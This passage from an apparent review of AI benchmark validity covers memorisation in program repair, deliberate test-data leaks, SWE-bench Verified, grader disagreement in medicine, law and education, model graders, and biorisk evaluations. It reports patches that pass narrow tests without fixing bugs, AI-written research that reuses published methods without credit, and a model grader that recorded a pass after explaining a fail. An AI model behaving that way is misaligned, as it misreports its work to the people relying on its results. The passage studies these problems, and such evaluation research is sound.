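One of the bugs, JacksonCore-5, is in a function that turns text into a number. The function mishandles scientific notation such as "1e0", which means 1. The table shows this bug at each of the four levels. The last column covers all the bugs. It gives the percentage for which a system found a patch that passed the tests, from the worst of the twelve combinations to the best.

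| Level | What the researchers changed | JacksonCore-5 at this level | Bugs with a passing patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Nothing | The original function, `_parseIndex` | 54–83 |
| Understand | The names of functions and variables | The same code, with the function now called `parseIdx` | 22–58 |
| Apply | The whole program, replaced by a small new one with similar faulty behaviour | A short new program that misreads numbers in a similar way | 72–94 |
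| Analyze | The project, with the same root cause planted in other real software | Code in the JSON-java project that checks a number one character at a time and trips over the same input | 3–23 |

The scores fall, rise above their starting point and then drop sharply, so they do not decline steadily from level to level. Some other papers quote the 2025 version of the study, which reported 13 to 41 per cent at Analyze. That version also placed the small new programs at Understand and the renamed bugs at Apply, but both placements were later changed.

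The models had probably seen many of the original bugs. Ma and colleagues found the Defects4J projects in StarCoder2's training data, which is open to inspection. The other five models could often explain a bug and complete its fix from a fragment of code. The best evidence that memorization affected the repairs comes from a bug called Compress-7. After the researchers renamed its functions, both systems running GPT-3.5 kept restoring the old names, and their patches failed.

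A patch identical to the developers' own is a less reliable sign of memory than it seems. At the Remember level, the models produced one for 6 to 23 per cent of the bugs. At the Apply level, the share of exact matches was higher, 18 to 34 per cent, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written those programs for the study and the models had probably never seen them. A small program often has one obvious fix, which a model can find without remembering it.

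The fall at Understand has two possible causes. Renaming makes a remembered fix harder to retrieve, but it also removes information. A reader can tell what a function is for from the name `_parseIndex`, but not from the strings of random-looking characters that Ma and colleagues used in one version of the test. Renaming would probably also slow down a programmer who had never seen the bug.

One way to separate the causes is to rewrite newer bugs, which have had less time to leak. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) replaced names with natural synonyms and restructured some of the code without changing what it did. The success rates of seven models on Defects4J fell by 4 to 16 per cent. The falls were smaller on a collection of bugs from 2023, as one would expect if memory had inflated the scores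 on the older Defects4J bugs.

De Koning and colleagues also measured how well each model could predict the original code, using the negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −log p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the next piece of text, so a high p means the text was easy for it to predict. Models' performance tended to drop more on bugs whose original code they predicted well. This again fits memorisation, but a model can also predict conventional code that it has never seen.

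In a small trial, Ma and colleagues added or removed comments, which don't affect how a program runs. The systems failed to find a passing patch in 70 of 144 attempts. But the trial used three bugs that every combination had repaired before, so some attempts would probably have failed even with the comments unchanged.

### A real project adds more than a harder bug

The step to Analyze gives the bug an unfamiliar form and also surrounds it with far more code. Ma and colleagues partly separated these two changes by writing another set of small programs in which the bug had the same root cause but looked different. The systems found passing patches for 72 to 94 per cent of them, almost the same as at Apply, so recognising an old cause in a new form was not much of an obstacle in a small program. Performance fell sharply on the real projects, although only 104 of the 217 bugs had a suitable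 match there, and those 104 may not be typical.

ChatRepair and CigaR also work from extracts, so they could not search the rest of the project. In a second study, Ma and colleagues used SWE-agent, which can search all of a project's code, on 190 Python bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The table compares the percentages of bugs with a passing patch.

| Level | Defects4J, working from extracts | SWE-bench Lite, with the whole project |
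|---|---|---|
| Remember | 54–83 | 32–61 |
| Understand | 22–58 | 24–55 |
| Apply | 72–94 | 88–96 |
| Analyze | 3–23 | 58–72 |

With access to the whole project, the systems did better at Analyze than on most of the original bugs. The programming language and the choice of models also changed, so access may not explain all of the difference. Still, the very low Analyze scores on Defects4J are weak evidence about analysis in general, because they may partly reflect missing information about the project.

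The high scores at Apply have a different weakness, which is that a patch can pass the tests without repairing the bug. Across all 217 small programs, an average of 88 per cent had a patch that passed the tests. When two of the researchers checked the results for 50 of these programs by hand, an average of only 44 per cent had a patch that really repaired the bug, with a range of 34 to 56 per cent depending on the combination of system and model.

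In one of the failures, a program had to split a typed command into its parts, and the only test used the command "$HOME". The patch passed but would have split "echo $HOME/bin" wrongly. A language model had written these tests, and many were too narrow. Tests in real projects also have gaps, and maintainers would reject some patches that pass them. Only one reviewer checked each case by hand, so nobody knows how often two reviewers would have agreed.

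The project took more than six months and cost over $42,800, and it left out the Evaluate and Create levels. Ma and colleagues regard judging between patches as a separate research problem, and they have not yet built tasks that require a new kind of repair.

### Adding the answers on purpose

Rebuilding old bugs shows the effects of leaks only indirectly, because nobody knows exactly what most of the models saw. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, caused the leaks themselves. They chose ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters that showed no sign of having seen the tests, and then trained them on the questions and answers. In the mild version they mixed the test material with 20,000 other examples. In the intensive version they used the test material alone and went through it three times. Averaged over the ten models, scores rose by these numbers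 of percentage points:

| Test | Content and format | Mild leak | Intensive leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science, multiple choice | 5 | 11 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects, multiple choice | 7 | 9 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic, written answer | 12 | 18 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions, multiple choice | 18 | 30 |
| RepliQA | Facts about invented people and places, written answer | 26 | 38 |

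RepliQA, the closest to pure recall, gained the most. But GSM8K, which requires calculation, gained more than MMLU, which contains many factual questions. The gains therefore neither rise nor fall consistently with Bloom's levels.

The table is not enough to determine whether recall or reasoning tests gain more, partly because models had more room to improve on some tests than on others. One model gained 93 points on RepliQA, so it must have started at 7 per cent or lower, whereas a model that starts at 50 per cent can gain at most 50 points. Sun and colleagues also set the maximum learning rate three times as high for the two tests with written answers, which allowed models to change more with each training step.

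RepliQA, which tests recall of invented facts, and GSM8K, which tests arithmetic reasoning, can at least be compared with each other. After the intensive leak, six of the ten models gained more on RepliQA, three gained more on GSM8K and one gained equally on both. Vicuna, an older model, rose by 55 points on GSM8K and 33 on RepliQA. A model that reasons poorly apparently has a lot to gain from leaked answers to reasoning problems. A fair comparison would need recall and reasoning questions on which a model starts with the same score, with both sets leaked in the same way.

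Leaked material also raises scores on tests of harder reasoning. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six tests, mostly of competition mathematics and science. Training the model on worked solutions to other problems raised its average score by about 11 points. Adding half of each test's questions, with worked solutions, to the training raised the average by about 9 more points.

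In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained small models from scratch, so they controlled all the training data. In a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, scores rose by about 1 point on questions whose answers appeared 4 times in the training data, and by 19 points on those whose answers appeared 144 times. The questions came from seven benchmarks, and the published results do not separate them by level.

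The same model was also trained on 500,000 arithmetic problems, which made up 0.09 per cent of its training data. On new one-step problems, its accuracy was over 99 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for a similar model trained without the arithmetic problems. On five-step problems, accuracy was 52 per cent with the training and 6 per cent without. The training helped much less on twelve-step problems, which had two more steps than any in the training data. Accuracy on these was 6 per cent with the training and 3 per cent without. In short trials with larger models, Bordt and Pawelczyk found that the benefit on one-step problems shrank from 45 percentage points to 8, because the larger models could already solve most of them.

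The usual defence against leaks is to reword the questions. Sun and colleagues tried 16 ways of rewording them, including synonyms, added context and translation into Chinese. None reliably protected all five tests better than leaving the questions unchanged. New questions on the same topics worked better. After a mild leak of MMLU, 12 per cent of the results on the original questions changed from wrong to right or the reverse. On new questions, only 3 per cent changed, both for those testing basic recall and understanding and for those testing analysis. But a language model wrote the new questions and answers, and some of the answers were wrong.

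People can write the new questions instead. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on newly commissioned problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, which showed that leaks had inflated some of the old scores. The strongest models of the time lost very little because they could actually do the arithmetic.

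### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Leaks do more damage when a test is also badly marked. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from public Python projects, and a patch succeeds if it passes the task's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it for two reasons. First, OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59 per cent had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. Second, every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or specific details of the task description, for at least some tasks.

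The two faults make each other worse. Suppose a test calls a function by a name the task description never mentions. A model that works out its own solution will probably choose a different name and fail, while one that remembers the original fix will use the right name and pass. On such a task, a pass is better evidence of memory than of skill at program repair.

A higher total score could therefore mean that a model was better at repair or that it had seen more of the answers. This ambiguity arose because the projects were public and the tests required details that only someone who had seen the fix would know, not because of the level of thinking the tasks required.

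### Old ideas that pass for new ones

A task that requires something new has no list of answers for developers to remove from the training data. Any published idea can act as a leak if the grader does not recognise it. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for existing work behind 50 AI-written research documents. The experts concluded that 24 per cent of the documents either paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from one, without giving credit. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed the matches. Automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at catching the copying.

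High agreement between graders would not reveal this problem, because two reviewers who both fail to recognise the source may both give an old idea full marks for originality. Gupta and Pruthi's experts found the sources because they were looking for them. They may have missed others, so the true share could be higher than 24 per cent. Human researchers also reinvent published methods, so the figure alone does not show that models do it more often than people.

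Legitimate practice is harder to distinguish from cheating at this level. Research requires reading other people's work, so training on published papers is not cheating in itself. It is normal to borrow a standard technique but not to present someone's whole method under a new name. Many proposals fall between the two, and reviewers have to decide how much borrowing is too much.

Mathematics has the same problem. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The problems came from a website run by Thomas Bloom, a mathematician unconnected to the taxonomy, who called the announcement a misrepresentation. His site listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers. One problem on the site, number 339, had a solution that was about 20 years old.

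In this case GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, but people described it incorrectly. Such a mistake would be harder to notice if a model reproduced an old proof from its training data without naming the source. A proof checker would accept the proof, and it would look like a discovery until somebody found the earlier paper.

These cases count against Esposito and Zhang's view that hard questions are less likely to leak than easy ones. They reason that specialists write hard questions in controlled settings and that fewer copies circulate, but they do not measure leaks. Their data come from micro1, a platform for expert workers, and concern the labour market for experts.

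Their argument is about secrecy more than difficulty. A hard question that a specialist writes for a closed test may well stay out of the training data, although Akhtar and colleagues found no measurable benefit from secrecy in the four private tests they had. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from public projects, so the hard ones could leak as easily as the rest. The Erdős problems had seemed hard enough to count as unsolved, but their solutions were publicly available.

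A closed test also gives less protection when the task is creative, because its builders cannot hide every earlier idea that a model might offer as an answer. Someone has to search the literature for each answer that looks original, and finding nothing does not prove that the idea is new.

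## Doctors, lawyers and essay markers: when graders disagree

When a task has no answer key, a model's score depends on who grades its answers. Reviewers can disagree about whether a research idea is new, and doctors can disagree about whether medical advice is sound. In several recent benchmarks in medicine, law, business and education, people independently marked the same answers, so we can compare how much they disagreed and look for the reasons.

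### How often doctors disagree about a chatbot's advice

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well language models respond in conversations about health. Doctors wrote criteria for a good response, and a model grader decides whether each response meets them. To check the model grader, OpenAI had doctors mark a large sample of responses. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) investigates why the doctors disagreed in their marks.

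Each mark records one doctor's opinion on whether a response meets a criterion. For example, a response might pass if it clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. The data contain 60,896 marks by 186 doctors on 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. The doctors disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas do not report a kappa, but their figures allow an estimate. About 94 per cent of the cases had exactly two graders, so treating them all that way changes little. The doctors gave a pass 77 per cent of the time, and two doctors who passed responses at random at that rate would often agree:

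chance agreement = 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.646

kappa = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

The doctors' agreement of 77.5 per cent is therefore only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Doctors also disagree this much about patients. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' diagnoses were 75 per cent concordant overall, but only 48 per cent for a borderline type of abnormality. In trials of a psychiatric manual, the kappa for major depression was 0.28.

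### What the disagreement depends on

Borgohain and Mariathas first asked why some marks are passes and others fails. The criterion being marked accounted for 15.8 per cent of the variation, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Which doctor gave the mark accounted for only 2.4 per cent, so differences in strictness between doctors are not the main problem. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual doctors lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

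The remaining 81.8 per cent is specific to the case. Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as noise, attributing it to doctors who react differently to particular cases or might mark the same case differently on another day. But some of it must come from real differences in the quality of the responses, since both doctors would pass an excellent response and fail a terrible one, and the analysis has no separate term for quality.

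The estimated kappa gives a rough idea of how large that part is. A kappa of 0.36 means that two doctors marking the same case share about 36 per cent of the variation in marks. The criterion accounts for about 16 of those 36 points, which leaves about 20 for shared opinions of the response itself. On this estimate, roughly 60 of the 81.8 points are disagreement.

The criterion matters less for whether doctors disagree than for whether a response passes. It explained between 3.6 and 6.9 per cent of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. Doctors disagreed more over criteria with more value-laden wording, such as whether advice is "appropriate", but that wording and the lengths of the criterion and response together explained only 1.2 per cent of the variation. Three language models judged which wording was value-laden, and their only moderate agreement with one another may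 have hidden part of the wording's effect.

Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, doctors had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases with disagreement, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0 |

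The odds of disagreement are the chance that doctors disagree divided by the chance that they agree. The odds were 0.39 (0.28/0.72) when context was missing and 0.15 (0.132/0.868) when there was no uncertainty, so they were about 2.55 times as high with missing context. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference.

When a question leaves out details, the doctors grading a response may each assume different ones. But if a user asks about a named drug on which medical opinion is divided, two doctors can still agree that a good response should acknowledge the disagreement.

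The comparison probably covers only the part of HealthBench that tests how well responses express uncertainty, because the three groups together have a disagreement rate of 19.2 per cent, exactly the rate for that part. The doctors may also have applied different criteria to the conversations with missing context, and those criteria may be harder to apply. But in another set of labels, on 3,230 cases, doctors also disagreed more often when there was too little context (35 per cent of cases) than when there was enough (26 per cent).

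Doctors disagreed most about middling responses and agreed on the clearly good or bad ones. This is partly arithmetic, because a response that one doctor passes and another fails has a middling pass rate. A weaker pattern remained when Borgohain and Mariathas left out the case in question while estimating a response's quality. How much graders disagree on a test therefore depends on which models' responses they read. A model that nearly always gives excellent advice would cause few disagreements.

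### Could Bloom's levels still matter?

Nobody coded HealthBench by Bloom's levels, so the results are not direct evidence on whether higher-level tasks cause more disagreement. Task level could still have a large effect even though the criterion explains so little of the disagreement, because a factor with a large effect can account for a small share of the variation.

In HealthBench, missing context doubles the rate at which doctors disagree but explains only 3.4 per cent of the variation in disagreement. To see how both can be true, suppose doctors disagreed on 15 per cent of cases under half of the criteria and on 30 per cent under the other half. The overall rate would be 22.5 per cent, as it is in HealthBench. The criterion would explain only about 3 per cent of the variation, because knowing it would still leave you mostly guessing which cases they disagreed on.

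HealthBench's graders could therefore disagree twice as much on criteria that call for judgement as on those that call for checking a fact. The weak result for value-laden wording is some evidence against a difference that large, but about 70 per cent of the criteria were mainly value-laden, which left few factual ones for comparison.

The level of thinking required may also vary between requests. One user may ask for the maximum dose of a painkiller, while another asks for a plan to manage three illnesses at once. Any effect of that difference would be part of the unexplained 81.8 per cent. HealthBench's labels for the theme and type of conversation did not reduce that figure, but they describe topics, such as emergency referrals, rather than the level of thinking required.

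The result for missing context is the better evidence that something other than the level of skill tested affects whether graders agree. Looking up a safe dose for a child is close to recall, but doctors may disagree about a response if nobody mentions the child's weight. They may agree more easily about a complicated case with a full set of notes.

### Law, examinations and office work

Lawyers and financial professionals agreed more often than the doctors did, on tasks at least as demanding. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 questions from 182 professionals, asking them to choose questions that require substantial analysis, interpretation or creative thinking. Each question has its own rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. Two experts marked answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the questions, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.589.

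The rubrics were designed so that graders would agree. Each criterion had to cover a single point, contain all the information needed to apply it and be something most readers would agree on. Under one criterion, a response loses points if it discusses a particular section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question. Writing sound tax advice may require analysis and invention, but a grader can apply this criterion by searching the text for the section number.

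HealthBench's doctors, by contrast, applied the same 34 criteria to thousands of responses. Criteria that have to fit so many conversations can hardly include the facts that matter in each one, which may be why the doctors agreed less.

Agreement was higher still on Brazilian university entrance examinations. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used questions that require written answers, and a language model split the official answers into criteria that a response either meets or doesn't. In 200 judgements of whether a response met a criterion, two reviewers agreed 94.5 per cent of the time, a kappa of 0.82. These two figures imply that the reviewers passed about 81 per cent of the criteria, close to the doctors' 77 per cent, so a different mix of passes and fails does not explain the higher kappa. But the check covered only 11 questions, each answered by five models.

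How closely graders appear to agree depends on the statistic used. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) analysed marks for 631 student answers in German, covering economics and medicine. One economics task asked students to argue for and against personalised nudges to save energy. The intraclass correlation reported for economics describes the average mark of several graders and ignores consistent differences in how strictly they mark. It ranged from 0.586 to 0.957 across all the economics criteria, but the moderate to excellent agreement these values suggest may not hold for individual graders' marks.

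Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between individual graders. Like kappa, it subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but it works with any number of graders. For the same marks, it ranged from 0.035 to 0.844 across the criteria. It was lowest for whether students had reached a clear conclusion about the energy nudges. The intraclass correlation for that criterion was 0.586, although the graders were unanimous on only 29 per cent of the answers.

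Like kappa, alpha can be low even when raw agreement is high, if most answers fall into the same category. In a task about pilots' pay, nearly every student had made a serious attempt. The graders were unanimous on whether the student had done so for 93 per cent of the answers, but alpha was only 0.147.

Baumartz and colleagues found no consistent difference in grader agreement between criteria about form, structure and subject knowledge. In medicine, 32 of 72 criteria reached an alpha that they consider at least tentatively acceptable, compared with 5 of 31 in economics. Many of the medical criteria check whether a student named a particular diagnosis or treatment, which is easier to verify than whether an economic argument is coherent. But doctoral students marked the medical answers and student assistants marked the economics ones, so the graders' experience may also have affected agreement.

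Some benchmarks have people judge a piece of work as a whole. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had professionals compare work from their own occupations without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. On the 220 tasks OpenAI published, two experts agreed on the better piece 71 per cent of the time. If there were no ties, agreement by chance would be 50 per cent and the experts' kappa would be 0.42.

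In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders wrote their own rubrics before marking answers to business case studies. Two graders' scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7 per cent of the time.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing more and less creative work. Participants worked with a chatbot to copy a target image, write a message to an employer and invent funny phrases from sets of letters. One participant turned CRTW into "Cats Request Tuna Weekends". Three people rated 54 submissions for each task. The average correlation between two raters was 0.39 for the copied images, 0.28 for the messages and 0.23 for the phrases.

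The table puts these results side by side. The Bloom levels are rough, since none of the studies coded them.

| Work marked | Approximate level | What graders had to go on | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance examinations (Santos and colleagues) | Understand to Analyze | Criteria from official answers | Kappa 0.82 |
| Legal and financial advice (Akyürek and colleagues) | Analyze to Create | Criteria written for each question | Kappa 0.59 |
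| Health conversations (Borgohain and Mariathas) | Mixed | 34 general criteria | Kappa about 0.36 |
| Economics answers (Baumartz and colleagues) | Analyze and Evaluate | Criteria, some needing judgement | Alpha 0.04 to 0.84; intraclass correlation 0.59 to 0.96 |
| Professional work (*GDPval*) | Often Create | Another piece of work to compare | 71 per cent |
| Business cases (*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*) | Analyze and Evaluate | Each grader's own rubric | 47 per cent within ten points |
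| Copied images (Morabito and colleagues) | Apply | The target image | Correlation 0.39 |
| Messages to an employer (same study) | Create | A written brief | Correlation 0.28 |
| Funny phrases (same study) | Create | The raters' sense of humour | Correlation 0.23 |

These statistics measure agreement in different ways. The 0.59 for legal advice and the 0.39 for copied images don't show that people agree better about legal advice, because one figure is for single yes-or-no criteria and the other is for overall ratings on a scale. The correlation of 0.31 between the essay readers of 1961 is most similar to the statistics in the last three rows.

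The three kappas are the easiest to compare. They track the specificity of the criteria more closely than they track Bloom's levels, since the legal and financial questions required at least as much analysis as the health conversations. In the last three rows, agreement falls as the work becomes more creative, but the graders also have less to check it against. With only 54 submissions per task, the differences between those rows could also be due to chance.

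### Language models as graders

Each *GDPval* comparison took an expert more than an hour, so comparing one model with a human professional on all 220 tasks takes over 220 hours. Because expert marking is so slow, most of these benchmarks use model graders, which perform an Evaluate task when they judge an answer against criteria. Researchers usually test a model grader by checking whether its marks match a person's as often as another person's do.

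By that standard, model graders do well in some fields. In law and finance, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini reached kappas of about 0.60 with the experts, slightly above the 0.589 between the experts. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.535. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another, but the doctors' own kappa was only about 0.36, which is a low standard.

In other fields, automatic graders fall short of human experts. On the Brazilian examinations, the model grader's kappas with the two reviewers were 0.69 and 0.64, compared with 0.82 between the reviewers, and it tended to be too lenient. On *GDPval*, the automatic grader agreed with experts 66 per cent of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, OpenAI's researchers do not consider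 the *GDPval* grader a full substitute for expert grading.

Experts' approval of a grader is a poor guide to whether its scores match theirs. In the business study, experts rated the automatic grading acceptable or mainly acceptable 96 per cent of the time. Yet its scores were within ten points of theirs in only 40 per cent of cases.

Baumartz and colleagues report that, for 91 of 103 criteria, a language model could replace one human grader without lowering agreement. But they chose the best result for each criterion from dozens of combinations of models and prompts. Only about 15 per cent of the replacements they tried did not lower agreement. They also describe earlier work by Emirtekin and Özarslan, in which model graders agreed with people more on factual and definitional criteria than on those requiring inference. This is some of the little direct evidence that marking gets harder for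 models as the thinking tested becomes more advanced.

Comparing a model grader with an average of human ratings can make it look better than it is, because an average contains less random error than one person's rating. Morabito and colleagues compared GPT-5's ratings with the average of their three raters. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how well a fourth person would have done, assuming that person agreed with the three raters as much as the raters agreed with each other.

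| Task | Two people | GPT-5 and the average of three people | A fourth person and that average (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied images | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Messages to an employer | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Funny phrases | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

Morabito and colleagues attribute the low figures for the open-ended tasks to subjectivity, not to an unreliable grader. The estimates suggest both are involved, because GPT-5 did at least as well as a person when it had a target image, but only about half as well on the messages and phrases. The small samples make this comparison uncertain too.

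A larger study, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), made a fair comparison by having three people and five models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rate the same 1,182 answers in three ways. The answers were to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of graders.

| What they rated | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
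|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer met the task's verifiable requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer contained made-up content | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

On the verifiable requirements, agreement between models and people was 88 per cent as high as agreement between two people. On the other two ratings it was only 58 and 66 per cent as high, even though the models agreed with one another about as well as people did.

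This design separates the difficulty of marking from the difficulty of the task. The questions, answers and graders were the same in every row, so agreement varied with what the graders had to decide, not with the level of thinking behind the answers. However, only one rating in the study had verifiable requirements, so other features of that rating may also have affected agreement.

In the row on made-up content, people agreed no better than they did on language, which is surprising because whether a statement is true seems like a factual matter. But an answer about local prices or home remedies may contain claims that a rater cannot check without research, and the rater may not have the time or sources for it.

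Averaging several graders' scores, the usual remedy for disagreement, works less well with models because it removes errors that differ between graders but keeps those they share. When Mukherjee and colleagues combined the models' scores, the results moved towards what the models had in common, not towards the human ratings. Models agreed with each other more than with people, and this gap was even wider when graders chose the better of two answers to a health question. Kappa was 0.45 between models and 0.13 between models and people.

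### Clearer rubrics that don't help

Graders may disagree because the rubric is unclear. If so, rewriting the unclear parts should bring their grades closer together, and may also bring them closer to what the rubric's writers intended.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this in October with five newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They split rubrics into smaller criteria and identified the ones the models disagreed on most. A language model then rewrote these criteria, sometimes adding examples, without seeing any human ratings.

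On a set of news summaries, the rewriting raised agreement between the models (alpha) from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting other criteria, on which the models disagreed less, had almost no effect, so the method had found wording that the models interpreted differently. But agreement with human experts did not improve. The measured change was −0.007, and the true change is unlikely to be more than about 0.04 in either direction.

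A rubric might require a summary to be "relevant" without saying whether background information counts. Rewriting it to exclude background gives all the models the same rule. If the human experts had thought some background useful, the models will now agree more with one another but less with the experts. The models' disagreement doesn't reveal which meaning the experts had in mind. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous criteria, then using human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

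On HealthBench, rewriting the criteria did not make the models agree more, but it changed only 5 of the 34. Alpha between the five models was 0.375 under the original criteria, close to the estimated kappa of 0.36 between doctors. The two statistics are nearly the same for yes-or-no marks, so newer models seem to disagree with one another about health advice roughly as much as doctors do.

Some grading errors had nothing to do with medicine. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response passes only if it does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a response containing only questions to grade. The model correctly explained that the response should fail, but then recorded a pass.

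### What a list of facts leaves out

The highest agreement in these studies came from criteria that turn a broad judgement into small checks, each of which a grader can settle by looking for a particular fact. Splitting alone does not achieve this, and a long list of vague criteria gives graders more opportunities to disagree. When Han and Kim presented the rubric for news summaries as a list of smaller criteria without rewriting any of them, alpha between the models fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556. In the German economics answers, graders agreed better on the total score than on most of the separate criteria, because errors on individual criteria partly cancel out in a total.

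Such criteria can miss whether the facts fit together. One Brazilian question concerns the role of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, in muscle contraction. According to the official answer, ATP provides the energy for the links between two proteins, actin and myosin, to come apart. The language model turned this into three criteria:

- The response states that ATP provides energy for the process.
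- It mentions that the links come apart.
- It names actin and myosin.

A student could write that ATP provides energy for contraction and that the links between actin and myosin detach when it runs out. This answer meets all three criteria as worded, but it gets the mechanism backwards, since muscles lock up without ATP. Two graders who followed the criteria would both give it full marks, although the question was meant to test understanding.

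Adding up points can also hide a fatal mistake. In PRBench, a response loses at most 10 points for each of the worst errors, which make it fundamentally invalid, harmful or unethical. Suppose a legal answer earns 90 of 100 points for relevant facts and sensible warnings, but tells the client to sue even though the deadline has passed. It would still score at least 80, though a senior lawyer reading the whole answer would probably refuse to send it.

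A better rubric could fix both examples by adding a criterion that requires the correct mechanism and a rule that caps the score of any answer with a fatal error. But the rubric's writer has to foresee each such problem, which gets harder as the work gets more original. A rubric written in advance for an inventive legal strategy will mostly reward the strategies its writer already knew. In 1956, Bloom's group had a similar worry about checklists for creative work.

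Comparing whole pieces of work, as in *GDPval*, avoids this problem because the expert can respond to anything in them, including a fatal mistake or an unexpected approach. But each comparison takes an expert more than an hour, and a second expert prefers the other piece 29 per cent of the time.

Benchmark builders could score a sample of answers with the rubric and also ask experts which answers they prefer overall and why. If the experts' preferences matched the rubric scores, the cheaper rubric could reasonably be used alone for the rest. If experts often preferred the answer with the lower score, their written reasons would show what the rubric had left out. Experts would still disagree about some answers, but the builders would see disagreement that the rubric scores alone had hidden.

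## Biological risk: from quiz questions to laboratory work

AI developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. The tests range from multiple-choice quizzes to trials in which beginners do laboratory work, so they cover much of Bloom's scale in one subject. Unlike most benchmarks, these tests are used to decide how strong a model's safeguards need to be, so the results have to show whether a model is dangerous, not only whether it is better than the last one.

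### Written tests, from recall to troubleshooting

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, compares many WMDP questions to a science quiz. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests the skills of a biology research assistant, such as reading figures and working with DNA sequences. In its ProtocolQA section, the test builders put a mistake into a published laboratory procedure and ask how to correct it. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks about problems in detailed laboratory scenarios. It is meant to test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that rarely appears in print.

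Three newer tests require written answers. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work and that are not online. SecureBio's World Class Biology covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks built from changes that scientists made to published procedures.

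The table compares these tests, and its Bloom levels are approximate. Most of the expert scores and recent results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a September report on the model's abilities and safety, and from SecureBio, which tests OpenAI's models before release.

| Test | Task and level | Format and marking | Experts, per cent | Models, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology part | Recalling facts (Remember) | 1,273 multiple-choice questions | Matched or overtaken by mid-2025 | Largely saturated by mid-2025 |
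| ProtocolQA | Correcting published procedures (Apply) | Multiple choice | Matched or overtaken by mid-2025 | Largely saturated by mid-2025 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | The same | 108 short answers | 54 (80th percentile) | 41 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures (Analyze) | 156 short answers | 36 (80th percentile) | 48 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| VCT | Troubleshooting virology (Analyze) | 322 questions; select every true statement | 22 (average) | 44 (o3, 2025); 56 (GPT-6 Astra) |
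| World Class Biology | Rare knowledge and experimental design (mixed) | 96 written answers; rubric | Below the best models | 53 (GPT-5.5, April 2026); 68 (GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026) |
| BenchBench-Protocol | Adapting a procedure (Apply to Create) | 149 written answers; rubric and model grader | No baseline | 59 (Claude Opus 5, 2026) |

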